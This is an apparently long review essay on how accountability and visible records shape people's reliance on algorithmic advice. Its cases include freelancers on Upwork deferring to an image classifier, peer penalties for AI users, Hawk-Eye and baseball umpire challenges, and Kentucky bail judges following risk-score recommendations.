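Wilkins's own experiment comes unusually close to comparing people whose choices are recorded with people whose choices aren't. Forty people played a computer simulation in which they could share resources with an automated agent. Half of them expected to be interviewed about it afterwards, and the other half believed that nobody was collecting data. No authority figure supervised either group.

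The groups differed significantly in how many resources they shared, in the player's score and in the agent's score, but not in the combined score, so there is no good evidence that accountability made the human and the machine better as a team. Players who expected an interview did not feel significantly more prepared to justify their decisions or report a significantly heavier workload. Wilkins calls the results inconclusive, which seems right given 40 people and eleven measures. The experiment combined the interview with the data collection, so it does not show whether being recorded would have been enough on its own.

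Raising the stakes is another way to make people care about a wrong answer. In *Raising the Stakes*, Haduong and Smith (2024) asked crowdworkers to spot fake reviews with AI advice, and put pressure on some of them by framing the payment as money they stood to lose. With more at stake, people used the advice more appropriately and more often discounted it when it was wrong. Adding an explanation from the AI did not change this effect. The crowdworkers did not have to persuade anyone or give reasons, so the improvement came from the financial consequences of being wrong. This pressure resembles outcome accountability, except that the crowdworkers had no audience.

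People who must answer to an audience try to guess what it wants. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla apply this to managers in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*. An operating decision, such as how much stock to order, stays mostly inside the firm. A reporting decision, such as what value to put on an asset in the accounts, will be seen by outsiders, and the researchers treat it as the setting with more accountability. They ask whether learning an adviser's accuracy rate affects reliance differently when the adviser is an algorithm and when it is a person. The worry, as with the known audiences in Tetlock's experiments, is that people will conform. A manager who expects the auditors to be impressed by an algorithm has a reason to follow it whether or not it is right. Operating and reporting decisions also differ in other ways, so comparing them would not isolate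 the effect of accountability as cleanly as randomly assigning instructions about accountability does.

### Responsibility shifted to the AI

Newer work has returned to the students' complaint, or perhaps relief, that the machine was taking responsibility away from them. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to classify prices with AI advice and randomly gave some of them explanations of the AI's individual answers. They counted "negative consultations", in which a person abandons a right answer for the AI's wrong one. Counting these at the bank would require the row of the log that records the officer's first judgment.

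Explanations made the system seem more transparent, which was directly associated with fewer negative consultations. But the added transparency also raised people's trust in the AI's competence and led them to attribute more of the responsibility to it, and through both of these effects it was associated with more negative consultations. Explanations may therefore make people feel that a decision is less their own, although employers often present them as a way to keep the human in charge.

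Matschak and colleagues randomised the explanations but only measured the feeling of responsibility, so their evidence that this feeling affects whether people go along with the AI is open to the same doubts as the pilots' self-reports. Someone inclined to go along with the AI may also be inclined to say that the AI was responsible.

Busuioc and Alon-Barkat, in *Can accountability moderate decision-makers' biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?*, propose an experiment that assigns accountability before people decide. It would test whether accountability reduces "selective adherence", the tendency to follow an algorithm when it confirms a stereotype and disregard it otherwise, which they had found among Dutch participants. To detect a change in this bias, they have to look at whose cases people override, because an officer with an ordinary agreement rate may be overriding refusals for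 applicants who remind her of herself.

### Which duty leads to more checking

Experimental evidence supports holding people accountable for accuracy or for overall performance, as both lowered students' rate of automation bias. There is much less evidence for holding people accountable for how they use the aid. That evidence comes from some pilots' self-reports, and the accountability that experimenters imposed on pilots had no measurable effect. This ranking agrees with the result of the forecasting tournament. The registered trial of accountability for an AI tool's errors is still running.

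People can be held accountable for accuracy only if someone knows the correct answers. The experimenters knew them because they had written the aid's mistakes themselves. A bank could do something similar by adding old applications with known results to an officer's queue and attaching deliberately wrong recommendations to some of them. The bank could then tell from her answers on those cases whether she checks the recommendations.

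## Freelance workers whose reliance on AI was shown to an evaluator

*Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2026) reports the most direct test so far of how a visible record of agreement with AI affects people. In this field experiment, the economist David Almog gave every worker an evaluator and varied what the evaluator could see, whereas the accountability experiments with students and pilots varied whether people had to answer for their work. Workers who knew that the evaluator would see how often they deferred to the AI deferred less often and made more mistakes.

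Almog attributes this to image concern, the worry about how others will judge one's ability, effort or confidence from a choice. This could in principle push people either way, since they might look lazy if they follow an AI or old-fashioned if they ignore it.

### Fifty blurred images

In July 2025, Almog advertised a half-hour, $10 job on Upwork, an online freelance marketplace, and hired 450 people in the United States with experience in data annotation or similar work. He told them that 30% would be offered $20 to repeat the task, and that scores from a human-resources specialist would guide the choice.

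Each worker sorted 50 blurred images into 16 categories, such as bear, clock and truck. After the worker chose, the software displayed an AI recommendation. If the two differed, the worker could keep the first answer or switch to the AI's, but could not pick a third category. Almog told everyone that the AI was right 85% of the time and that it sometimes misclassified images that people find easy.

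He randomly assigned about 150 workers to each of three conditions and told them exactly what the specialist would see.

| Condition | What the specialist saw | Extra message to the worker |
|---|---|---|
| Private | Final accuracy | None |
| Public | Final accuracy and how often the worker switched to the AI's answer | None |
| Public with information | The same as in the public condition | The specialist knows that all candidates have a solid track record |

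All workers also read that the specialist would score them on their likely accuracy in another AI-assisted session of the same task. The software tracked switches in every condition, so the difference between the private and public groups comes from showing the switching rate to someone with influence over rehiring. The design therefore doesn't test whether a record affects people who expect nobody to read it.

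### Fewer switches and more mistakes

The two public groups behaved almost identically, so Almog combined them.

| | Switching hidden | Switching visible |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer (all images) | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched when the AI disagreed | 64.0% | 56.0% |
| First answers correct | 55.3% | 56.1% |
| Final answers correct | 79.1% | 76.4% |
| Seconds spent on the first answer | 21.3 | 23.4 |

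Over 50 images, workers whose switches to the AI's answer were visible to an evaluator switched about two fewer times and gave between one and two fewer correct final answers. Their agreement rate, which also counts images where their first answer already matched the AI's, fell from roughly 83% to 79%.

These workers do not seem to have made up for the lost advice by working more carefully. They spent about 10% longer on their first answers, although the evidence for that difference is weaker than for the others, and those answers were not significantly more accurate. They were also no better at choosing when to switch. They were right as often as the private group when they switched, and less often when they kept their own answer.

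In the private group, the AI's advice raised accuracy by 23.8 percentage points over the workers' first answers. In a simulation, Almog undid 14% of that group's switches at random to match the lower switching rate of the public groups. The gain fell to 20.4 points, close to the 20.3 points the public groups actually gained. Being watched therefore lowered accuracy about as much as undoing those switches at random.

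No worker was as accurate as the AI when working alone. Someone who switched to the AI's answer at every disagreement would have scored about 85%, better than the average in either group. The share of workers who beat the AI with its help fell from 24.7% to 18.5% when switching was visible to the evaluator. These results match the prediction that a visible record leads people to display independence even when it means making fewer correct decisions.

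The message about track records made no detectable difference to the effect. Switching fell by 4.0 points in the plain public group and by 4.6 in the group that received the message. Almog had expected the message to reduce the effect, because a specialist who already trusts the workers has less to infer from their switching. In a questionnaire, workers often explained that the reassurance had raised the specialist's expectations, which they tried to meet by using the AI less. But the message covered only the workers' past work, and an employer who also told them that switching was welcome might get a different result.

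### The fear of seeming unsure

To find out what the workers feared, Almog let each of them choose one of three statements to emphasise in the feedback that future employers would see on their Upwork profile: that they worked hard, were skilled, or had confidence in their own judgment. He told workers in the public groups that the feedback would also report whether they had relied on the AI more or less than average.

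| Statement chosen | Private group | Public groups |
|---|---|---|
| Hard worker | 57.3% | 48.7% |
| Skilled | 30.8% | 25.5% |
| Confident in own judgment | 11.9% | 25.8% |

Because the choice had real consequences, it is better evidence than a questionnaire about feelings. Later questionnaire answers followed a similar pattern. Workers rated confidence the least important of the three traits to signal in general, but the most important to signal when working with AI.

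However, the instructions also told the public groups that heavy reliance on AI might concern future employers and that the chosen statement could help address this. The results therefore show which trait workers use to answer such a concern once an employer has raised it. This problem doesn't affect the reduction in switching, because the workers had finished the images before they learned about the feedback. About 30% of workers in the public groups asked Almog to leave out information about their AI use, and he then removed it for everyone.

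*Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) presents an economic model that suggests why overriding an algorithm could impress an employer. In the model, some workers predict better than the algorithm and others predict worse, and only the workers know which kind they are. Predictions would be most accurate if skilled workers trusted themselves and less skilled workers followed the algorithm, but then only skilled workers would ever override it, so overriding would be a sign of skill.

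In an invented example, half the workers are skilled and right 90% of the time, and the rest always follow the algorithm. A manager who sees an override then knows that the worker is skilled, even if the override proves wrong. When a worker agrees with the algorithm, the manager puts the chance that the worker is skilled at only 47% if the prediction is right and 9% if it is wrong. Less skilled workers therefore have a reason to override too, so they would not keep following the algorithm every time. Weitzner shows that they will sometimes override an algorithm that is better than they are, although this makes their predictions less accurate.

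The freelancers only partly fit this account. None of them was better than the AI, so overriding it could not have been a sign of greater skill. The share who wanted to advertise their skill also fell when their AI use would be disclosed. But an employer doesn't know in advance that no worker can beat the AI, and workers may hope that looking confident will also make them look skilled.

### What workers deducted for using AI

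Almog also had 93 rehired workers from the public groups rate one another. Each scored 20 real profiles from 0 to 100, seeing only accuracy and the switching rate. A high score made the rater more likely to be paired with that person, and raters earned $0.25 for every correct answer their partner gave in the second job. They therefore had a financial reason to care only about future accuracy.

On average, they added one point for each percentage point of accuracy and deducted 0.36 for each percentage point of switching. One image out of 50 is two percentage points, so each wrong answer lowered the score by 2 points and each switch lowered it by 0.72. Three switches lowered it by 2.16 points, slightly more than one wrong answer did. With these weights, someone with 70% accuracy who switched on 10% of images would score higher than someone with 80% accuracy who switched on 40%.

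| Effect of one switch | Accuracy | Deduction for switching | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects a wrong answer | +2.00 | −0.72 | +1.28 |
| Replaces one wrong answer with another | 0 | −0.72 | −0.72 |
| Gives up a right answer | −2.00 | −0.72 | −2.72 |

A worker who expects such an evaluator should switch to the AI's answer only if this raises her chance of being right by more than 36 percentage points. Suppose she thinks the AI is 85% likely to be right. If she is 60% sure of her own answer, switching adds 25 points, which is worthwhile when only accuracy counts but not under these weights. If she is 40% sure, switching adds 45 points and is still worthwhile. In Almog's model, she stops following the AI when she is 49% sure of her own answer, rather than 85%.

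Even at this exchange rate, the public groups lost more from their caution than they gained. Switching 4.3 percentage points less reduced their deductions by about 1.5 points, but they lost 2.7 points through lower accuracy. These averages have margins of error, and the workers may have expected a harsher evaluator. Still, someone who planned carefully would have given up only the least valuable switches, and Almog's simulation suggests that the workers chose which switches to give up more or less at random.

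Of the 70 raters whose scores depended significantly, in the statistical sense, on AI reliance, 69 penalised it. Almog concludes that the workers projected their own standards onto the specialist. They may instead have learned the standard from him, since all these raters had already read that heavy reliance might worry employers. The deductions also show only what the workers thought of AI use, and the specialist may have judged it differently.

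The penalty could be defended as a judgement of ability. If two people both finish with 80% of answers correct, the one who switched less must have had more correct first answers or gained more from each switch, and a rater might take either as a sign of ability. But the partner in the second job could consult the same AI, so it is unclear why ability without the AI should count for so much.

### Embarrassment without a financial cost

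The freelancers risked losing a second job. An earlier experiment, *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025), removed that motive. Almog recruited 220 US residents through Prolific, a website for research participants, and gave them the same kind of task. They earned a $5 bonus if their final answer for one randomly chosen image was correct. Everyone then joined a video call of a minute or two, in which Almog told them whether they had won. Half knew beforehand that he would also review how often they had switched to the AI's answer and compare this with the average.

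Switching fell from 44.0% to 39.5% in the group expecting a review, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.2%. Almog estimates that these participants rejected advice that was right 85% of the time for answers that were right about 25% of the time, which reduced their chance of the bonus. Forty-two of the 110 said the upcoming call made them uncomfortable, compared with 27 of the 110 who expected only their result. Those expecting a review were also less likely to strongly agree that they had used the AI well.

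Accuracy fell by 2.7 points, the same as on Upwork, although the call was only a brief conversation with a stranger and nobody's future work depended on it. But the two experiments used different people and different kinds of observation, so subtracting one effect from the other would not show how much of the Upwork result came from money.

In the video-call experiment, only participants who were not white reduced their switching. That was an exploratory comparison within a small sample, and the larger Upwork experiment found a similar effect across ethnic groups. The difference may have been chance, or may have depended on appearing on camera.

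### How colleagues judge people who use AI

Other research suggests that the workers' fear is realistic. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) conclude in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* that AI can make people more productive but harms how others see them. Their earlier poster, *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2024), summarises three of their studies. Employees expected to look lazier and less competent if they got help from AI rather than another source, and evaluators did judge AI users that way. In a hiring task with real incentives, people who did not use AI themselves were less likely to hire AI users.

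Doctors judge each other similarly. In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025), 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins, an American hospital system, read about a physician treating a patient with diabetes. They rated the physician's clinical skill at 5.93 out of 7 when the description did not mention generative AI, 4.99 when the physician used it to verify a decision, and 3.79 when it was the main decision-making tool. Yet the clinicians considered generative AI useful for making accurate assessments.

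In Yang and colleagues' study, using AI only to verify a decision roughly halved the penalty. Almog's freelancers used AI this way, because they always answered first, but raters still marked them down for switching their answers. Those raters also knew how accurate each freelancer had been, whereas Yang and colleagues' clinicians read a description and saw no results. A good record of accuracy therefore does not remove the penalty.

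Some people will pay to punish AI users. Niszczota and Grützner (2026), in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, gave 491 people in Britain a small sum that they could spend on reducing the bonuses of others who had counted emojis. They destroyed 36% of a person's bonus if that person had used AI on all five tasks, and about 10% if the person had used it on none. Participants who regularly used AI themselves increased the punishment less steeply as the other person's AI use rose.

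In the same experiment, participants destroyed 11.5% of the bonus of people who only claimed not to have used AI, compared with 9.7% when the software had confirmed it. The difference is small, but it suggests that a reliable log can protect people who worked without AI from the suspicion of hiding its use. Among people who relied fully on AI, those who admitted it lost slightly less than those whose use the software had revealed.

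The penalty also appears among people who are used to AI. In a survey experiment by the software company Atlassian, *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring*, 94% of American knowledge workers used AI at work, but they were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend a colleague who disclosed using it for a prominent project, although the output was identical. The penalty for using AI was stronger among younger participants in *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, in which 1,030 people judged advertisements for fictitious family doctors.

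### From image labels to loan decisions

The specialist on Upwork saw how often workers changed their answers, which is different from how often they agreed with the AI. A worker whose first answers all matched the AI's would have had an agreement rate of 100% and a switching rate of zero. If a bank's log left out first judgments, officers would be spared the embarrassment of visibly changing their minds, but auditors could not count switches.

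The loss of accuracy depended on the AI being much more accurate than the workers. The workers' first answers were right 55% of the time, so most refusals to switch were mistakes. If a loan officer's overrides are usually right, because she knows things the AI does not, a small push towards independence might not reduce her accuracy and could even improve it.

The job also lasted only half an hour. The effect remained steady over the 50 images, but workers didn't have enough time to learn how an evaluator treats people who rely on AI. Loan officers may discover over several years that their manager doesn't mind them relying on it, or minds more than they thought.

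The Upwork workers did not have to give a reason for overriding the AI, and they faced no special blame if the override was wrong. Mistakenly overriding the AI and mistakenly switching to its answer reduced accuracy by the same amount, but only switching also hurt the worker's image. Where employers or courts blame people for overruling a machine, as radiologists may expect, this concern about image competes with pressure to follow the machine.

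Concern about image can also lead people to use AI more. Some technology companies have ranked employees by how many tokens, the units of text used to measure AI use, they go through. According to Roytburg (2026), in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*, Amazon employees reportedly ran an AI tool on trivial tasks to climb such a ranking. The company had told them that the ranking would not affect performance reviews, but several worried that managers were watching it anyway. In The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, a software engineer at Microsoft also admitted to inflating their token count to avoid being seen to use too few.

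These rankings measure how much people use AI, not whether they accept its recommendations, and the evidence is a few accounts from employees. But like the freelancers, the Amazon employees doubted an official statement about what counted and acted on their own guesses about what evaluators wanted.

Almog suggests making individual choices less visible as one remedy. A bank could keep the full log for auditors but give the manager who decides on promotions only a measure of accuracy, as in the private condition. That would work only if officers believed the manager couldn't see the rest.

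## Tennis and baseball officials corrected in public by ball tracking

Unlike the freelancers on Upwork, who saw the AI's answer before finalizing their own, officials in professional tennis and baseball make their calls before seeing the ball-tracking system's result. If a player challenges a call, the system gives a binding ruling in front of the crowd. Since officials call first, review can affect their initial calls only because they know they might be corrected in public or because they have been corrected before.

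### Two mistakes with different remedies

Hawk-Eye uses six to ten cameras to reconstruct where a tennis ball landed. Its makers report an average error of 3.6 mm for a ball 67 mm wide. From March 2006, players at a growing number of tournaments could use it to challenge calls. They had two or three challenges per set and lost one only if the challenge failed. A large screen showed the ball's path and landing point, and the call changed if these contradicted it.

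Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2026), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, studied how ball-tracking reviews affected officials' first calls. They stress that wrong "in" and wrong "out" calls have different remedies. If officials call a ball "in" during a rally and Hawk-Eye shows that it landed out, the reversal settles who won the point. But a wrong "out" call stops play, and the rally can't be resumed. The chair umpire must judge whether the other player could have returned the ball, and award the point or order a replay. Players can dispute that decision too, so an official who is unsure has a reason to call the ball "in".

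### Recovering the first calls

At some tournaments, Hawk-Eye recorded where balls landed before players were allowed to challenge calls, so the researchers could measure accuracy the same way with and without review. They used about 474,000 bounces from men's singles matches played between 2005 and 2008, 109 without review and 589 with it. They left out clay courts, where umpires could already check the mark the ball left.

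The Hawk-Eye data recorded where each ball landed and who won each point, but not the calls, so the researchers had to infer the mistakes. If a player hit the ball out and still won the point, for example, the officials must have missed it. If every shot landed in and the last player to hit the ball lost, the officials must have wrongly called that shot out. For matches with review, the researchers linked records of challenges to individual points to restore the original calls. They checked these links against videos of 43 matches and found that 136 of 144 challenges were linked to the right point.

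They then compared mistake rates for balls landing at similar distances from the line, adjusting for speed, score, round and level of tournament. The comparison measures the combined effect of challenges, immediate public reversals and their remedies. It does not isolate the effect of visibility, because television commentators had already been using Hawk-Eye replays to expose mistakes. Formal penalties are an unlikely explanation, since the bodies that graded officials did not use Hawk-Eye results for the first couple of years.

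### A shift towards calling balls in

With review, officials wrongly called more balls in and wrongly called fewer balls out.

| Where the ball landed | Mistake | Change with review (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 mm outside the line | "In" | +8.6 | −0.1 to +16.3 |
| Up to 20 mm inside the line | "Out" | −4.1 | −11.4 to +4.0 |
| 20 to 40 mm inside the line | "Out" | −7.7 | −13.6 to −1.3 |

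Without review, officials called about 25% of balls that landed just outside the line "in", so an increase of 8.6 points is large. However, the intervals for the two groups closest to the line include zero. The evidence is stronger for a difference between the two sides of the line. Mistaken "in" calls rose by 8.6 points, while mistaken "out" calls fell by an average of 5.9 points across the two inside groups, a difference of 14.5 points (p = 0.034).

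Officials called 42.8% of balls within 20 mm of the line in without review and 49.0% with it, so review brought them closer to an even split. Their earlier lean towards "out" fits research on how people perceive moving objects. The change seems to have been gradual. The share called in was falling by about 0.6 percentage points a month before review and rose by about 0.6 points a month afterwards.

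Nobody assigned review to tournaments at random, and nearly all the tournaments without it came earlier. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers compared each event with itself, using only events they had observed both with and without review, such as Miami and Cincinnati. The contrast fell from 14.5 to 10.2 points and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.152). Leaving out one event at a time gave estimates between 7.7 and 12.5 points, so no single event produced the pattern. This comparison includes only 17 tournament editions, and its result is compatible with either a large shift or none.

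### After a reversal

The researchers also looked for changes within matches, where the tournament and the officiating crew stay the same. After Hawk-Eye overturned a call on screen in front of everyone, officials shifted their later close calls away from that mistake. They called fewer close balls in after an "in" call was changed to "out", and more in after the opposite correction.

Any challenge draws attention to a call, so it is useful to compare successful challenges with failed ones. After a successful challenge to an "in" call, calls shifted towards "out" by 6.7 points more than after a failed one (p = 0.078). After a successful challenge to an "out" call, they shifted towards "in" by 11.5 points more than after a failed one (p = 0.004).

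Almog and colleagues suggest that officials react more strongly to a reversed "out" call because the mistaken call had interrupted play. In one version of their analysis, each additional reversal of an "out" call moved later calls 8.9 points more than a reversal of an "in" call (p = 0.032). But the gap between the 6.7 and 11.5 points could easily be chance (p = 0.363). The evidence that officials respond to public correction is stronger than the evidence that they respond more to one kind of reversal. Players choose which calls to challenge, so these comparisons are not experiments.

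### Overall accuracy and the 2024 version

An earlier version of the research drew more attention for its result on accuracy. According to Kellogg Insight's *AI Has Entered the Court. Is This Changing Umpires' Calls?* (2024), the officials' overall mistake rate had dropped by 8%. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) notes that the earlier version explained the shift towards calling balls "in" with a model in which being overruled is psychologically unpleasant.

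The November 2026 version is more cautious on both points. For balls within 100 mm of the line, it estimates that the mistake rate was 1.1 percentage points lower with review (standard error 0.8), a drop of about 8% from the original rate. The difference is not statistically significant, and the data are consistent with anything from no change to a fall of more than two points.

Officials showed no sign of taking less care because Hawk-Eye would catch their mistakes, but the average combines calls on which they improved with calls on which they got worse. For balls landing between 20 and 100 mm from the line, the mistake rate fell by 1.7 percentage points on serves and 2.0 on other shots. For serves landing within 20 mm, which are fast and extremely hard to judge, it rose by 7.3 percentage points.

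The current version also lists several possible reasons for the shift but doesn't choose between them. Supervisors might have encouraged it, although a leading official told the researchers that nobody had instructed umpires to call more balls in. Officials might have learned from the corrections or responded strategically to the risk of being corrected. They might also have wanted to avoid embarrassment or the awkward second ruling. Embarrassment would be similar to the concern for image that led freelancers to reject good advice.

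The researchers' counts make it less likely that officials were only trying to minimise public reversals. With review in place, Hawk-Eye reversed 297 of 7,543 "in" calls within 100 mm of the line (3.9%) and 192 of 6,647 "out" calls (2.9%). On these averages, an official with only that aim would have leaned towards "out". Officials instead shifted towards "in", which makes more sense if they found it more unpleasant to have an "out" call reversed than an "in" call. The averages may not hold for the very closest balls, though, where the calls changed most.

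### When review is worth its cost

Almog and colleagues show that if officials change their calls in response to a review system, a tournament can't judge whether the system is worth its price just by estimating how many current mistakes it would correct. Their figures are raw rates for balls within 100 mm of the line, not adjusted for differences between matches.

| Mistakes per 100 calls | "In" | "Out" | Total |
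|---|---|---|---|
| First calls without review | 5.6 | 8.3 | 13.9 |
| First calls with review | 6.2 | 6.3 | 12.5 |
| Left after correction, if officials had not changed | 3.7 | 6.5 | 10.2 |
| Left after correction, as observed | 4.1 | 4.9 | 9.0 |

Players got 33.8% of the mistaken "in" calls corrected and 21.6% of the mistaken "out" calls. Applying these percentages to the officials' old mistakes gives the third row, in which review removes 3.7 mistakes per 100 calls. Mistakes actually fell by 4.9 per 100 calls, because the officials also made fewer to begin with. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful and correcting them has no drawbacks, the system's benefit is about 32% larger than the simple forecast of 3.7 implies.

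The general formula allows the costs to differ. For each kind of mistake, let E₀ be its rate without review, E₁ its rate in first calls with review, and η the fraction that review corrects. An uncorrected mistake costs w, and correcting one costs k. The saving per call is then:

E₀ × w − E₁ × [(1 − η) × w + η × k]

The tournament adds up the savings for the two kinds of mistake and buys the system if the total exceeds its price per call. The simple forecast uses E₀ in both places.

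A mistake can still do harm after the call is changed, as when a player who was winning a rally has to replay the point. The term k represents this harm. If a corrected mistake does as much harm as an uncorrected one, the simple forecast shows no benefit from review. Any benefit then has to come from officials making fewer mistakes.

The two kinds of mistake may also differ in how much harm they do. Compared with the forecast, the officials' response left about 0.4 more mistaken "in" calls per 100 and 1.6 fewer mistaken "out" calls. If a mistaken "in" call does more than about four times as much harm as a mistaken "out" call, the response makes the system less valuable than forecast, even though fewer mistakes remain.

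Almog and colleagues illustrate how officials' response to ball tracking can change whether a tournament should buy it. Their example uses a charge of $50,000 per court per week, the upper end of what Hawk-Eye reportedly cost in 2007. With an assumed 625 close calls a week, that is $8,000 per 100 calls. Suppose a mistaken "out" call costs $400, a mistaken "in" call costs $4,000 and corrections are free. A forecast that ignores the officials' response gives a saving of about $8,300 per 100 calls, which would justify buying the system. Allowing for that response reduces the saving to about $7,400, so the tournament should not buy it.

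The ten-to-one ratio is invented, but such ratios are realistic in other work. A bank that lends €12,000 to someone who defaults may lose most of the money, whereas refusing a good borrower costs it only the profit on the loan. If review led loan officers to refuse fewer good borrowers but make a few more bad loans, their error rate could fall while the bank lost money.

### Baseball's challenge system

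Major League Baseball began using a similar system in 2026. When a batter does not swing, the umpire behind home plate judges whether the pitch passed through the strike zone, and calls a strike if it did and a ball if it did not. The batter, pitcher or catcher can challenge the call immediately, and a screen shows the tracked pitch. Each team starts with two challenges and keeps those that succeed. *Inside Baseball* (2026) reports that the league had experimented with automated calls since 2019, and that 47% of fans preferred challenges, 30% human umpires alone and 23% full automation.

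Lee and colleagues analysed 4.1 million calls from 2015 to August 2026, along with 8,447 challenges from the 2026 season. They separated where umpires place the edge of the zone from how consistently they apply it, using this model:

Probability of calling a strike = 1 / (1 + e^(−(d + α)/σ))

Here d is how many inches inside the edge of the automated zone a pitch is, α is how many inches beyond that edge the umpire's own boundary lies, and σ measures how blurred that boundary is. If σ is 1 inch, an umpire calls a strike on 27% of pitches an inch outside their own boundary and on 73% of those an inch inside it. An umpire with a smaller α calls fewer strikes, and one with a smaller σ more reliably tells apart pitches on either side of their boundary.

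In 2026, the boundary of the strike zone that umpires called moved inwards by more than expected from the trend of the previous 11 seasons, while its sharpness stayed close to its trend. Umpires' mistakes changed in line with this shift. The table covers pitches within three inches of an edge, for three of the six pitch types that Lee and colleagues studied.

| Type of pitch | Strikes wrongly called on outside pitches, 2015–25 → 2026 | Balls wrongly called on inside pitches, 2015–25 → 2026 | All mistakes, 2015–25 → 2026 |
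|---|---|---|---|
| Four-seam fastball | 41.9% → 25.0% | 15.3% → 15.4% | 27.1% → 19.9% |
| Curveball | 43.5% → 29.2% | 14.3% → 15.5% | 26.1% → 21.9% |
| Changeup | 40.8% → 20.2% | 13.3% → 18.1% | 26.9% → 19.2% |

For changeups, the overall mistake rate fell by 29%, but umpires wrongly called 36% more of the true strikes as balls. For fastballs, nearly all of the improvement came from outside pitches. Anyone who looked only at the last column would conclude that umpires had simply become better at seeing the ball.

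Review may not explain all of the improvement. The league introduced a new definition of the strike zone in the same season, and the table uses the new zone to score every year, so some earlier calls counted as mistakes may have been correct under the definition umpires used at the time. Lee and colleagues adjust their estimates of the boundary for the change of definition, but every umpire entered the new system at the same time, so there is no comparison group.

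Umpires also changed how they treated star batters. They had tended to give batters with All-Star selections a smaller zone than other batters, but these differences narrowed in 2026. The evidence for a similar narrowing among pitchers is weaker. Umpires continued to favour whoever was behind in the count, calling more strikes at three balls and no strikes than at no balls and two strikes.

Individual corrections had a short-lived effect. After a challenge turned a ball into a strike, umpires called a larger strike zone at that edge for the rest of the game than they did after a failed challenge (p = 0.014). The opposite adjustment, after a strike became a ball, was not statistically significant (p = 0.145). Neither effect was detectable at the start of the umpire's next game, although small lasting effects could have been missed. The season-long shift therefore probably came more from the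 new zone or the constant possibility of a challenge than from umpires learning from particular reversals.

Other work looks at which side is likely to challenge. Batters challenge strikes, while pitchers and catchers challenge balls. If only the batting team has challenges left, an umpire can be overruled for wrongly calling a strike but not for wrongly calling a ball. Michopoulos, Newberry and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of unequal pressure in *Avoiding Being Caught*. According to Almog and colleagues' summary, they found that it can shift the umpire's threshold within a game. The new strike zone would be unlikely to explain such a shift, because it stays the same throughout the game.

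### Calls that nobody challenges

Blum (2026), in *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut*, reports that catchers' challenges succeeded far more often than batters'. Players mostly challenge calls they think are wrong, so the 54% is not umpires' overall error rate. They also leave many mistakes unchallenged. Lee and colleagues found that when a call was wrong by one to three inches, batters challenged roughly 19% to 30% of the time, and pitchers and catchers 31% to 65%.

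*Challenge or Pass?* (2026) describes one such call. Starling Marte of the Kansas City Royals took a called third strike with two outs and two runners on base. Public tracking data put the pitch outside the strike zone. His team had both challenges left, but he did not use one, so the strikeout ended the inning.

The corrections are an unrepresentative sample of umpires' mistakes. Umpires are corrected on a larger share of the strikes they wrongly called balls than of the balls they wrongly called strikes, so an umpire who learned only from reversals would get a distorted picture of which way to adjust.

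Researchers can correct for this in baseball and tennis because the cameras track every ball, including those nobody challenges. A bank doesn't find out whether the applicants it refuses would have repaid, so it could not tell whether audits had made its officers too cautious.

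## Bail judges who depart from an algorithm's recommendation

A bail judge's mistakes, like a loan officer's, are visible only when she is too lenient. If she releases a defendant who then commits a violent crime, everyone can see that she was wrong, but if she jails someone who would have stayed out of trouble and come back to court, nobody will ever know. Many American judges now also receive an algorithm's recommendation, which critics can later compare with the decision. A judge who followed it can shift some of the blame for a bad outcome to the algorithm's designers, a protection the economist Alex Albright has called "reputational cover."

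### How a score becomes a recommendation

Bail decisions set the conditions, often financial, on which a defendant can leave jail before trial. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studies these decisions in Kentucky, where a pretrial officer interviews each arrested person, adds up points for risk factors such as missed court dates and pending cases, and phones a judge within 24 hours. The judge decides in a few minutes.

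The points predict whether the defendant will miss court or be rearrested. The officer tells the judge only whether the resulting level is low, moderate or high. From March 2011 to June 2013 the scoring stayed the same, but on 8 June 2011 a new law attached a recommendation to two of the three levels.

| Points | Level | Recommendation before the law | Recommendation after the law |
|---|---|---|---|
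| 0–5 | Low | None | Release without money bail |
| 6–13 | Moderate | None | Release without money bail |
| 14–24 | High | None | None |

A score can rank defendants by risk, but someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Kentucky's legislature set the threshold at 14 points, and 90% of cases fell below it. Judges had previously set bail without requiring money in only 32% of cases. A threshold of 4 would have matched that rate.

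A judge who departed from the recommendation had to give a reason, but a few words to the officer on the phone, such as "flight risk", were enough. For certain drug charges, a separate section of the law requires a judge who denies release to document the reasons in a written order (reproduced in Justia, 2011).

The general rule was mandatory. Under the 2011 text in Justia's *Pretrial release and bail options*, the court "shall order" a low-risk defendant's release on a promise to return or an unsecured bond, which costs nothing up front. Judges kept their discretion because the text refers to the risk a defendant poses, and a judge could find that risk higher or lower than the score indicated.

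### Separating the advice from the information

Most courts introduce a risk score and a recommendation together, so either could cause a change in decisions. In Kentucky, judges could already hear the risk level before the law added a recommendation, so the recommendation gave them no new information about the defendant. Albright used about 131,000 first bail decisions to estimate the recommendation's effect, using high-risk cases as the comparison group because they never received one.

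| Cases | Rate of bail without money used as baseline | Estimated increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| All low- and moderate-risk cases | 31% | 15 |
| Cases close to the 14-point line | 16% | 6.2 |
| The same, adjusted for judges who had ignored the risk level | 16% | 4.6 to 6.2 |
| Misdemeanours with no risk factors | 66% | About 15 |

The second row compares defendants just below the cutoff with those just above it. Before the law, those just below were already 6.5 points more likely to get bail without money, because the officer described them as "moderate" and fewer of them had felony convictions. After the law, the gap was 12.7 points. The 6.2-point increase is the estimated effect of the recommendation.

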